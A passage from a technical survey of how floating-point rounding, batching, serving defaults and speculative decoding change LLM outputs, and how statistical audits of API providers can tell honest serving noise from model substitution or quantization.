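| 0.9999 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Measurements fit this pattern fairly well. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) compared greedy outputs from runs of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model that differed only in how many tokens the software processed per pass. By token 64, 32% of the outputs had diverged. At a constant rate, 54% would have diverged by token 128, and 60% actually had. In the same study, batching four prompts together changed 69% of outputs within 128 tokens, while repeating the reference run changed none of 60 outputs.

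Treating tokens as independent is still only an approximation, because the risk of divergence varies widely between answers. Some answers contain several near-ties and some contain none. Suppose half of all 200-token answers are certain to match, while in the other half each token matches with probability 0.98. The average probability per token is 0.99, but 51% of the answers match in full, compared with 13% if every token had a probability of 0.99. Cooper and colleagues predicted the share of diverging problems from their gaps and shifts, treating positions as independent, and their predictions were typically 1.5 times the share they measured. Uneven risk would produce this kind of overestimate.

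Repeated runs are not independent either. If two fixed setups disagree on a prompt, they will disagree at the same token each time the prompt is run in the same batches. Sending that prompt 100 times therefore gives the auditor much less information than sending 100 different prompts.

### Why replay gives a cleaner measure

When two models write freely, the only useful observation for the auditor is where their texts first differ. After that point, each model is continuing a different text, so their tokens are no longer directly comparable. Long texts make the comparison even less informative. Over 2,000 tokens, a setup that matches the reference 99% of the time per token will almost never reproduce the whole text, and one that matches 99.9% of the time will do so only 14% of the time. In most trials, the auditor will see a different text from the reference with either setup.

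Replay avoids this because both sides have the same history at every position. A flip at token 50 then counts as one mismatch and has no effect on token 51. In the same 2,000 tokens, the auditor would expect about 20 mismatches from the first setup and two from the second. Zhu and colleagues also held the history fixed when they measured numerical error, because branching texts would have confounded the measurement.

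Replay resets the tokens but not the KV cache, so the provider's and auditor's caches can contain different rounding errors. Researchers disagree on how much this matters. *MarginGate* found no measurable drift in the cache before the first flip in dense models. Khan and Kumar R found that when their software processed several tokens per pass, the cache entries it wrote were about as noisy as the passes themselves. When they recomputed each doubtful token in a separate pass using the old cache, 58 of 100 outputs still differed from the reference, compared with 61 when they recomputed nothing. When they rebuilt the cache first, none differed. The two results may both be right, because *MarginGate* studied changes in batch size, while Khan and Kumar R studied changes in the number of tokens per pass.

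### A thousand answers to one prompt

The best-known demonstration of the whole process is a test by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab. He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture of experts with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, for 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, he got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two completions picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. Batch-invariant kernels removed the variation.

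All 1,000 completions had the same first 102 tokens, which ended by giving Feynman's birth date as May 11, 1918. They split at token 103, where the model named his birthplace: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so a reader would not suspect a fault from either one. The 992 must have split many more times afterwards, because even the most common full text accounts for so few of them.

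Eighty distinct texts is also a small number for 1,000 runs of 1,000 tokens each. If each run had added random noise at each step, far more of the texts would probably have been unique. Rounding can produce only a limited set of results at each step, one for each way the kernels split up the sums, and many batches lead to the same split.

For the same reason, changing the batch sometimes has no effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, run alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight identical prompts gave a different answer, starting at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 matched the solo run. Similarly, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching shifted the gap between the top two logits at about 55% of positions when the text was 256 tokens long, but at none when it was 512. A researcher who had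 tested only at 512 tokens would have concluded that the model was batch-invariant.

### What happens to accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues provide the broadest controlled comparison of configurations, in a paper retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* for NeurIPS 2025. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion weights, including two *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. Each model ran with greedy decoding on two mathematics benchmarks and three levels of a coding benchmark. They used 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, and tested each configuration in bf16, FP16 and FP32.

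The table gives their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The length figures are standard deviations in tokens, computed for each problem and then averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy: bf16 / FP16 / FP32 | Length: bf16 / FP16 / FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 / 5.7 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
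| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 / 6.0 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 / 1.3 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The abstract describes the largest effects as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length. Since these are standard deviations, the best and worst configurations must differ by more. But one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same DeepSeek-Qwen model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point in bf16.

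Its texts were much less stable than its scores. In BF16, 99.6% of its MATH500 responses differed between at least two of the 12 configurations, and the first difference came after 65 tokens on average. The different working usually led to the same final answer, or at least left the number of correct answers about the same. An auditor who compared benchmark scores would therefore see far less of the noise than one who compared texts. FP16 delayed the first difference to token 395 on average but still left 86% of the responses different, while FP32 reduced that share to 5.8%.

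The study also tested sampling at temperature 0.7, where the results are less clear. For Qwen2.5-7B, average AIME accuracy over 16 runs was identical across six configurations in FP32, but varied across them with a standard deviation of 0.7 points in bf16. That is consistent with a seeded sampler in which rounding occasionally changes the chosen token. But for the DeepSeek-Qwen model, with 64 runs, the spread was larger in FP32 than in bf16. With only 30 problems, ordinary sampling variation is large enough to hide the effect of the number format.

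### Long reasoning and larger models

Later measurements confirm that long answers rarely stay identical when the hardware changes. In Cooper and colleagues' bf16 runs, every AIME answer differed between GPU types for two models, an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. On average, the first difference came a little after token 200, although the answers can run to thousands of tokens.

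FP32 arithmetic made the differences rarer and also delayed them. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the DeepSeek model's answers that diverged did so after an average of 3,551 tokens in FP32, compared with 145 in bf16. The FP32 average is based on very few cases, possibly a single question.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to be noisier than dense ones. Karvonen and colleagues found more benign noise in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture of experts than in the two dense 8-billion-parameter models they tested. Expert routing would explain this, but the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

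There is little evidence on the largest models. Zhu and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion weights, and *MarginGate* tested models of up to 14 billion. Of the measurements here, only the Feynman test used a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and it used a single prompt. Its outputs first split at token 103, which is within the range Cooper and colleagues found for much smaller models, but with a different prompt they could easily have split at token 10 or not at all.

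## Which serving choices change the output without changing the model?

Besides rounding, honest providers introduce differences when they set a default temperature, add instructions to the prompt, or speed up decoding with a second model. These choices leave the weights unchanged and are often undocumented, and some change the text far more than rounding does.

### Sampling defaults

A lower default temperature leaves greedy text unchanged but makes sampled text more predictable. An auditor who measures how surprising the text is to the reference implementation will see a shift that a different model could also cause. A dishonest provider can therefore adjust the temperature to hide a change to the model. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a Llama model with 4-bit weights to about 0.89, where the average surprise of its text matched that of the original model's text at temperature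 1. Tests based on that average then did little better than guessing.

In the earlier three-token vocabulary, with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, a top-p of 0.9 would keep only the first two tokens, rescaled to 73% and 27%. A stricter cut-off at the provider is fairly hard to detect, because an outsider needs many responses to notice that rare tokens never appear. A false accusation is more likely when the auditor's copy uses the stricter cut-off, because an honest provider's text will then contain tokens that the copy could never have produced.

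Penalties can change greedy text too. A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. With a penalty of 1.5, the leading token's logit falls from 2 to 0.5 once the model has used it. Its probability drops from 67% to 31%, and the second token becomes the most likely, at 51%. *Repetition penalties* scale the logit down instead. *API-TAIL* accepts penalties partly because the developer of one of its test models applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint. The Ollama engine applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. When Pape and colleagues switched it off, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model gained 11.67 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

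An auditor can't always override such defaults. *API-TAIL* sent 20 prompts to each of 36 endpoints at temperatures 0 and 1, and classed six endpoints as ignoring the temperature setting. Greedy comparisons with those endpoints would produce mismatches whatever model they served. An ignored seed changes which sample the customer gets but leaves the output distribution unchanged. It therefore doesn't affect tests that compare distributions, but any test that tries to reproduce a sample from the supposed seed will fail badly.

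### Changes to the prompt

A *system prompt* is a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. If the provider adds one without saying so, the model answers a prompt the auditor hasn't seen, and any token of the answer can change. According to its documentation, one endpoint in *API-TAIL*'s sample adds its own system prompt to requests for Qwen3.8-27B. The test for model substitution flagged this endpoint in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with longer ones. It flagged the three endpoints that served the same model with heavily quantized (4-bit) weights in at most 0.3% of audits.

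The *chat template* marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Models learn one format in training, and small departures from it can hurt performance. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama adds an extra beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the text, even when the user has already applied the template. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 8.34 points. For comparison, Cai and colleagues found that quantizing a larger Llama model to 8 bits lowered its score on a different benchmark by 0.33 points. Templates also change between releases, and Karvonen and colleagues found two public providers using an older one.

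A new tokenizer version can have a similar effect. If it splits a word differently, the model reads different tokens for the same text. An auditor who replays the answer with the old split may then find it improbable, even if the provider served it honestly.

### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* lets a small model write much of the text without changing the large model's output distribution. The small model, called the drafter, proposes the next few tokens. The large model, called the target, scores them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one, and the software accepts or rejects each in turn.

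*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) gives the rule and a short proof. Let $p_i$ be the drafter's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the target's.

1. Draw a token $a$ from the drafter's distribution.
2. Accept it with probability $\min(1, q_a/p_a)$.
3. After a rejection, draw a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, q_i - p_i)$.

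If the drafter gives a token at least as much probability as the target does, so that $q_i \le p_i$, the token can be output only through step 2, with probability $p_i \times q_i/p_i = q_i$. If the drafter gives it less, step 2 always accepts it, which contributes $p_i$, and step 3 adds the missing $q_i - p_i$, so the total is again $q_i$. Suppose the target gives A 60% and B 40%, while the drafter gives A 80% and B 20%. The software keeps three-quarters of the drafted As, which leaves A at 60%, and replaces the rest with B, which raises B from 20% to 40%.

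Speculative decoding can still give a different token for the same seed. Suppose a simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below A's probability, and B otherwise. If the seed produces 0.7 and the target model gives A a probability of 0.6, plain decoding picks B. A drafter that gives A a probability of 0.8 picks A, and the software will probably accept it. Over all seeds, both methods give A 60% of the time, but for different seeds. Daliri and colleagues point out that updating the drafter alone changes the text that a fixed seed produces. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that some schemes with several drafts are sensitive to changes in the drafter's logits even when the drafted tokens stay the same.

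Daliri and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the drafter and the target both choose tokens by the Gumbel-Max trick with the same random terms. The software accepts the drafter's choice only when it matches the target's, and otherwise uses the target's. The output then depends only on the seed and the target, though the software accepts slightly fewer drafted tokens. Without such a scheme, even an auditor with the right seed would need to know how the software chose each token and would have to run the drafter too. Karvonen and colleagues sketch this procedure but have not tested it.

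Under greedy decoding, the software accepts a drafted token only if it is the target model's own top choice, so the text should match plain decoding. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation page qualifies this with "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics". In the experiment by Khan and Kumar R, greedy texts diverged when the target model checked four drafted tokens in one pass, and each divergence began where the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other. When they gave every pass the same width, plain and drafted texts agreed on all 100 prompts, so the differences came from the width of the pass rather than the drafting. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) supports the claim about distributions, reporting no detectable difference in token frequency between samples of about 9,200 tokens from each method at temperature 1.

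Newer software makes the pass width less predictable. vLLM (2026) describes a feature that adjusts how much of the draft is checked at each step. On Khan and Kumar R's GPU, passes of two and three tokens gave identical logits, as did passes of four, five and six, but none of these matched a single-token pass at any position. Varying the width would therefore change the rounding only when the width moved from one of these three groups to another.

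Some providers may use a looser rule for accepting drafted tokens, which changes the output distribution. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a 1-billion-weight drafter scored 74.0% on a mathematics benchmark under the exact rule and 76.8% under one looser rule. Customers of such a service get a blend of two models, and a benchmark would not reveal it. According to *SpecPilot* (2026), requiring identical outputs rejects exact systems, while checking task accuracy misses faulty ones.

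### Which settings leave a trace in the text?

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) measures how visible several of these settings are to an auditor who sees only text. Its method, IRIS, asks an endpoint for something random, such as 16 bits or eight digits. Language models are bad at this, and the strings they produce most often differ from model to model. A classifier trained on answers from known models estimates how likely each answer is to come from the advertised model, and IRIS averages these estimates over several requests.

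The researchers then compared endpoints or settings with the same nominal model, ignoring length and formatting. The table gives the AUC from eight answers.

| What differed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0 and any higher temperature | about 0.99 |
| Neighbouring temperatures | about 0.58 |
| Temperatures 1.5 and 2.0 | about 0.5 |
| Minimal and high reasoning effort | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B: 16-bit at one provider, 8-bit at another | 1.00 |
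| Llama 3.3 70B: two providers with different stated precision | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: 4-bit at one provider, 8-bit at another | 0.67 |

Temperature zero is easy to recognise because the endpoint keeps repeating itself. One model returned the same 16 bits 80 times. The signal between neighbouring temperatures shrinks with the square of their difference, so the random-string test can barely detect small changes. Other auditors may be able to detect more. Karvonen and colleagues, using the model's weights and many more tokens, could detect a change from 1.0 to 1.1 by average surprise.

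The results for precision are harder to interpret because each pair also involved two different providers. The 8-bit Qwen endpoint returned only one or two distinct strings per 100 requests. A temperature near zero would produce the same pattern, so the perfect score may be weak evidence about quantization.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that IRIS responds to the underlying model and is mostly unaffected by legitimate adjustments. Their figures support this for temperature but less well for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In audits of 80 answers, IRIS flagged a different model 78% of the time, a neighbouring temperature 8% of the time, and a change of reasoning effort 61% of the time. They say customers can see a change of reasoning effort in their token counts, but an auditor who did not check those counts could easily mistake it for model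 substitution.

They also tested 4-bit against 16-bit copies of small Qwen3 models on their own machines, so differences between providers could not affect the results. They called an answer suspicious if it was more unusual than about 95% of the 16-bit copy's answers. For the 0.6-billion-weight model, 42% of the 4-bit copy's answers were suspicious when the task was to write 16 random bits, but only 6% were when the task was to pick a number up to 100. That 6% fell to zero once the classifier ignored length. In a second round of the random-bits task, without length features, the suspicious share rose with model size, from 35% at 0.6 billion weights to 74% at 1.7 billion and 100% at 4 billion.

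From this they calculate that about 30 requests would expose a provider that sends 10% of traffic to the 4-bit copy of the largest of these models. But that number gives only a 95% chance of seeing at least one suspicious answer. In a control with two 16-bit runs of the smallest model, up to 3% of answers were suspicious. At that rate, 30 requests to an honest provider would also produce at least one suspicious answer about 60% of the time. It is also unclear whether the trend continues to larger models, given the weak DeepSeek result and the 4-bit endpoints that passed *API-TAIL*, although the tests and 4-bit formats differ.

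The auditor's own copy also has serving defaults that can change its output. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B locally through Ollama and got 42 different strings from 120 requests for 16 bits. A commercial gateway serving the same model returned 88 different strings from 100 requests. A single answer could distinguish the two with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers attribute the gap to quantization and top-k truncation in the local copy, so an auditor who used that copy as the reference would have wrongly blamed the gateway.

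### When is it still the same model?

Karvonen and colleagues provide the best data for comparing the differences that honest and dishonest setups produce. Their reference implementation ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture of experts in bf16 on an H200 GPU with vLLM. They replayed text from other setups through it, using the seed the provider was supposed to have used. At each position, they measured how far the provider's token fell below the reference's choice in combined score. Most of these gaps are zero, so the table gives the 99th percentile, along with how many tokens the reference's top-k and top-p settings would have ruled out.

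| What the provider ran | 99th-percentile gap | Tokens ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The same setup | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| A100 GPU | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Hugging Face software instead of vLLM | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.52 | 0.40% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.41 | 0.27% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.35 | 1.14% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.40% |
| Top-p 0.85 instead of 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.00% |
| A different seed | 4.27 | 0.01% |

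The unquantized model on Hugging Face's software was further from the reference than the 4-bit model on vLLM when measured by the size of the gap, but closer than the 8-bit model when measured by the share of tokens ruled out. The Hugging Face runs did not stand out for two 8-billion-parameter models. An 8-bit KV cache disturbed the output about as much as a change of GPU. No single threshold on the gap would pass every setup with the original weights and precision and fail every quantized one.

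Someone therefore has to decide what counts as the same model. Defining it by its weights is simple and matches the name on the invoice. IRIS comes close to this definition, leaving temperature changes out of scope because a provider that bills by the token earns nothing extra from them. But a provider can keep the weights and still make the answers much worse, as happened when Ollama added an extra token. Applied strictly, the definition also counts any quantization as a substitution, even when hardly anyone could notice it. *API-TAIL* avoids this by including some quantized copies among its legitimate configurations.

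Karvonen and colleagues define honesty by a full specification, which fixes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. Most rows of the table can be clearly judged against such a specification, but few customers receive one. It also doesn't fix the engine, so they had to make that decision themselves. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest results because the deviations were too large.

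They add that it is up to the user which differences to accept. Zhou and colleagues similarly allow a difference of $\epsilon$ between the contracted and delivered distributions. A tolerance can reflect what a customer cares about, and someone drafting emails may accept an 8-bit cache that a researcher reproducing an experiment would not. Karvonen and colleagues include the 8-bit cache among the faults that their test should catch, but they also suggest using it to calibrate how much noise to tolerate. Setting a tolerance requires a measure, and the two columns of the table rank the same setups differently. For an ordinary endpoint with no published specification, the auditor therefore has to write one, including the permitted engines and precisions, before running the test.

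A false-positive rate has no meaning until the specification defines which serving choices are allowed. *API-TAIL* flagged the endpoint with the added system prompt in 79% of short-response audits. If the weights alone define the model, the endpoint is serving the right model and 79% is a very high false-positive rate. If the specification requires that prompts reach the model unaltered, 79% is the test's power. The 4-bit endpoints were flagged at a rate of at most 0.3%, which is a very low false-positive rate if 4-bit quantization is allowed and almost no power if it isn't. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model. Zhang and colleagues count these as detections of real differences in quantization and kernels, but an auditor who permits any kernel would have to count some of them as false alarms.

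## How does noise mislead tests that see only text or log probabilities?

An auditor without the seed or the provider's help has only the returned text and, on some endpoints, the log probabilities. Several tests use this evidence. Each assumes something about how an honest endpoint responds, and serving noise causes false alarms when it violates that assumption.

### Exact matching of greedy text

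The simplest test counts how many greedy answers from the endpoint match those from the auditor's own copy of the model. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, none of the 100 answers matched. This result is useless to an auditor, because an endpoint serving a different model would also produce no matches.

Rounding alone may not explain why none of the 100 answers matched. If a change of GPU flips 0.2% to 0.5% of tokens, as the logit gaps measured by Cooper and colleagues suggest, between 37% and 67% of 200-token answers should still match. Either the answers must have been much longer, or the endpoints must have differed from the local copies in a larger way, such as in the chat template or the precision of the weights, and the auditor can't distinguish these causes by exact matching.

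Repeated answers match more often when they are short. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) put 40 prompts to each of 165 models through OpenRouter, asking for one-word answers such as a random number or a favourite colour. At temperature zero, with three tries per prompt, a single provider's answers agreed for 90.4% of the combinations of model and prompt. When Bruckner pooled answers from different providers of the same model, the rate fell to 84.5%. The extra disagreement comes from deployments that each give a stable answer but differ from one another, so repeating the question would not remove it. Agreement would probably be higher for ordinary questions, since a request for a random choice leaves several answers almost equally likely.

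### Model equality testing

An auditor can test whether the endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as the reference's, rather than require identical answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) samples answers from both at temperature 1 and measures the distance between the two collections. Its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are exactly equal on the chosen prompts.

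The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It depends on a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers are. (Statisticians call $k$ a kernel, but it has nothing to do with GPU kernels.) If $y$ and $y'$ are two reference answers to a prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ are two endpoint answers, then

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

averaged over the prompts. If both sides have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. If answers resemble their own side more than the other side, it is positive.

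For $k$, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}.$$

"The cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2. "The cat sat" and "well the cat" score 0, because the extra word puts everything out of line. With this choice of $k$, the distance simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sum_{i}\sum_{v} \big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2,$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ are the probabilities that token $v$ appears at position $i$ in a reference answer and an endpoint answer. The test therefore looks only at how often each token appears at each position. Squaring also makes it much less responsive to small shifts than to large ones. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each. A logit shift of 0.063, the median between GPUs, moves them to 51.6% and 48.4% and adds 0.0005 to the distance. A shift ten times as large adds 0.047, nearly a hundred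 times as much.

Two finite samples will differ somewhat even if the distributions are equal, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance can produce. The auditor can estimate this by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference and computing the distance for each pair. Alternatively, the auditor can run a *permutation test*, which means pooling the answers, repeatedly shuffling the labels "reference" and "endpoint" among them, and recomputing the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. The permutation test needs no extra reference samples but can have less power.

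With 25 prompts, 50-token answers and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. Power varied widely around this median. The table gives the share of tests that flagged a quantized copy and the share that flagged another sample from the same full-precision model.

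| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |

So the test can hardly distinguish an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B from the original, although it always catches an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B. It also loses power on commercial endpoints, which often return plain text, so the auditor has to compare characters instead of tokens. Under those conditions, it detected a swap between the 8B and 70B models only 75% of the time.

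Rounding noise that varies between requests has little effect on this test. Chauvin and colleagues, who used the test as a baseline for their log-probability method, note that the randomness of sampling far outweighs such noise. A constant offset, however, makes the null hypothesis of exact equality false, so a sufficiently sensitive test will flag an honest provider given enough samples.

The number of samples needed to detect a GPU shift depends on the prompt. For a two-way choice at 50%, telling the typical shift from chance would take about 16,000 single-token answers from each side, at 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The World Cup question from Wimbauer and colleagues would take only about 120 from each side, because the probability of "Yes" was 38% on one honest setup and 56% on another. An auditor with a normal budget would usually miss the shift, but could detect it if a prompt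 happened to be this sensitive.

Gao and colleagues also compared the same weights in FP32 and FP16, two formats that most auditors would accept. Their position-matching test had little power to separate the two, but other tests, including some that count exact repeats, reached perfect power with enough samples. This appears to be direct evidence that number format alone can cause a false alarm, but the experiment's design may account for part of the result. The researchers drew their samples, with replacement, from stored pools of answers, 15,000 per prompt in FP32. Two samples of 100 from the same pool share about 0.67 answers per prompt, or about 17 over 25 prompts, just because the same stored answer is drawn for both. Samples from separate pools lack this source of repeats, so a test that counts exact repeats could tell the pools apart even if the formats behaved identically.

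The auditor must first be sure that the endpoint and the reference model receive the same prompt. The standard templates for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 insert the current date. Gao and colleagues compared the prompt token counts that providers reported with their own and found that the providers were not using the Llama 3.1 template, so the researchers switched to the older Llama 3 template. Their audit accepted both FP32 and FP16 as legitimate and flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints.

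### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also work from text alone but use the trusted copy to score it. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and many from the copy, say 100. The copy then gives each answer a score based on how far down its own list of candidate tokens the answer's tokens ranked. The statistic is the endpoint answer's place among the others:

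$$u = \frac{\text{number of the copy's answers with a lower score}}{\text{number of the copy's answers}},$$

with ties broken at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the values of $u$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A smaller model tends to choose tokens that the copy considers unlikely, so its values pile up at one end, and a standard test of uniformity picks this up.

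In this design, a single machine does all the scoring, so rounding in that step affects both sides alike. Serving noise enters only through the tokens the provider draws, where sampling randomness again swamps most of it. The test also uses ordinary prompts and only one answer to each, so a provider would struggle to recognise it and treat it differently. The researchers report that it detects quantization, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution with more statistical power than earlier methods when queries are limited. They have not tried the test on a provider that knows exactly how it works, and the method needs a local copy of the model, which rules out closed models.

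The test is weakest against 8-bit quantization, which barely changes the model's answers. Suppose quantization moves the average of $u$ from 0.50 to 0.52. A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a test of the average would need roughly 1,600 prompts to detect the change with 80% power. The calculation is the same if the 0.02 shift comes from a different engine, a slightly stricter top-p or another GPU, so an auditor who collects enough prompts to detect the 8-bit model will also flag an honest endpoint with a shift of that size.

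### Log probabilities against a trusted copy

An auditor who sees only text needs 2,500 sampled answers to estimate a 50% probability to within about one percentage point, while a single log probability gives it directly, up to rounding noise. With access to log probabilities, the auditor can request them for a prompt, compute the same values on the reference implementation and average the absolute differences. This test assumes that the average stays small for an honest endpoint.

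Cai and colleagues compared log probabilities across engines and GPUs, and the two versions of their paper reach different conclusions. In the April 2025 version, they treated log probabilities as the strongest evidence available without special hardware, and their main complaint was that few providers returned them. In the revised abstract, they say that nondeterminism defeats log probabilities, and they describe software-only methods in general as "fundamentally unreliable."

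Hardware noise can hide small changes to a model more easily than large ones. In the replays by Karvonen and colleagues, moving to an A100 GPU widened the score gap more than 8-bit weights did but less than 4-bit weights did. Score gaps don't translate exactly into average differences in log probability, but judged by score gap, a tolerance just wide enough to pass the A100 would also pass the 8-bit model but not the 4-bit model.

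Sending more requests doesn't solve this, because averaging doesn't remove constant offsets. The auditor would have to know which GPUs and engines the provider uses and measure their offsets separately, but commercial providers rarely publish which ones they use.

### Log-probability tracking

An auditor can avoid most constant offsets by comparing the endpoint with itself over time. Chauvin and colleagues treat every returned log probability as a draw from a distribution, and their null hypothesis is that the distribution is the same in two periods. Their example of an unchanged endpoint is the GPT-4.1 values, which fluctuated around stable averages for two weeks.

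The auditor sends the same short prompt $N$ times in each period and asks for one token with its log probabilities. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in any of the responses. Endpoints return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token near the cut-off can be missing from some responses. Chauvin and colleagues fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

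The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, using ten responses per period. The changes included fine-tuning (further training), adding random noise and pruning (setting some weights to zero). The table compares the method with model equality testing and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
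|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC averages over easy and hard changes, and the methods differ most clearly on the hard ones. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the pruning of about one weight in a thousand. The test that used algebra questions required one in sixteen to be pruned, and model equality testing required half. Tracking also detected a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that makes much smaller changes to the model.

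These results include only some of the noise found in production. To imitate other customers' traffic, the researchers mixed 16 test prompts with 48 random prompts of varying lengths in every batch. The honest side of the comparison therefore includes noise from sharing a batch with other requests. It doesn't include noise from changes in batch size or hardware, because every batch had 64 requests and ran on the same engine and the same type of GPU.

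The permutation test can go wrong when such noise follows a pattern. Shuffling the labels is valid only if any response could equally well have come from either period. Suppose a provider serves afternoon traffic from one type of GPU and night traffic from another, and the values from the two types differ by more than the noise on either. If the auditor collects ten responses for one period in the afternoon and ten for the other at night, the real labels separate the values perfectly, and only about one random shuffle in 92,000 would separate them as well. The auditor gets a p-value of about 0.00001 even though the model is the same. Spreading each period's requests over whole days would prevent this mistake.

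For real endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule than a p-value. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 hourly responses and reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. If $S$ followed a bell curve, a 12-standard-deviation rise would practically never occur by chance, so the choice suggests they had little confidence that noise on real endpoints would follow one. They say they chose the rule because they had no ground truth and needed to avoid false positives on endpoints with high variance. It produced 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints.

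The stricter rule is much less sensitive than the test measured in the laboratory. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and a single step of fine-tuning would almost certainly change them by far less. The AUC of 0.915 therefore applies to a more sensitive test than the one used to monitor the commercial endpoints.

A provider's move to new GPUs can also cause a lasting change in $S$. Chauvin and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this from a new model, and argue that providers should disclose either change because both affect reproducibility. For someone testing only for model substitution, a detection caused by a hardware migration is still a false alarm.

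### When near-ties are the signal

The tests above try to average out noise or outweigh it with a stronger signal, but Black-Box Border Input Tracking (*B3IT*) depends on it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which needs only text. It finds prompts on which an endpoint's top two tokens are tied or almost tied, called *border inputs*, and later checks whether the same prompts still produce both tokens.

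Their theory explains why ties are so informative at low temperature. For two candidate tokens, the strength of the evidence in each answer comes down to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\delta^2,$$

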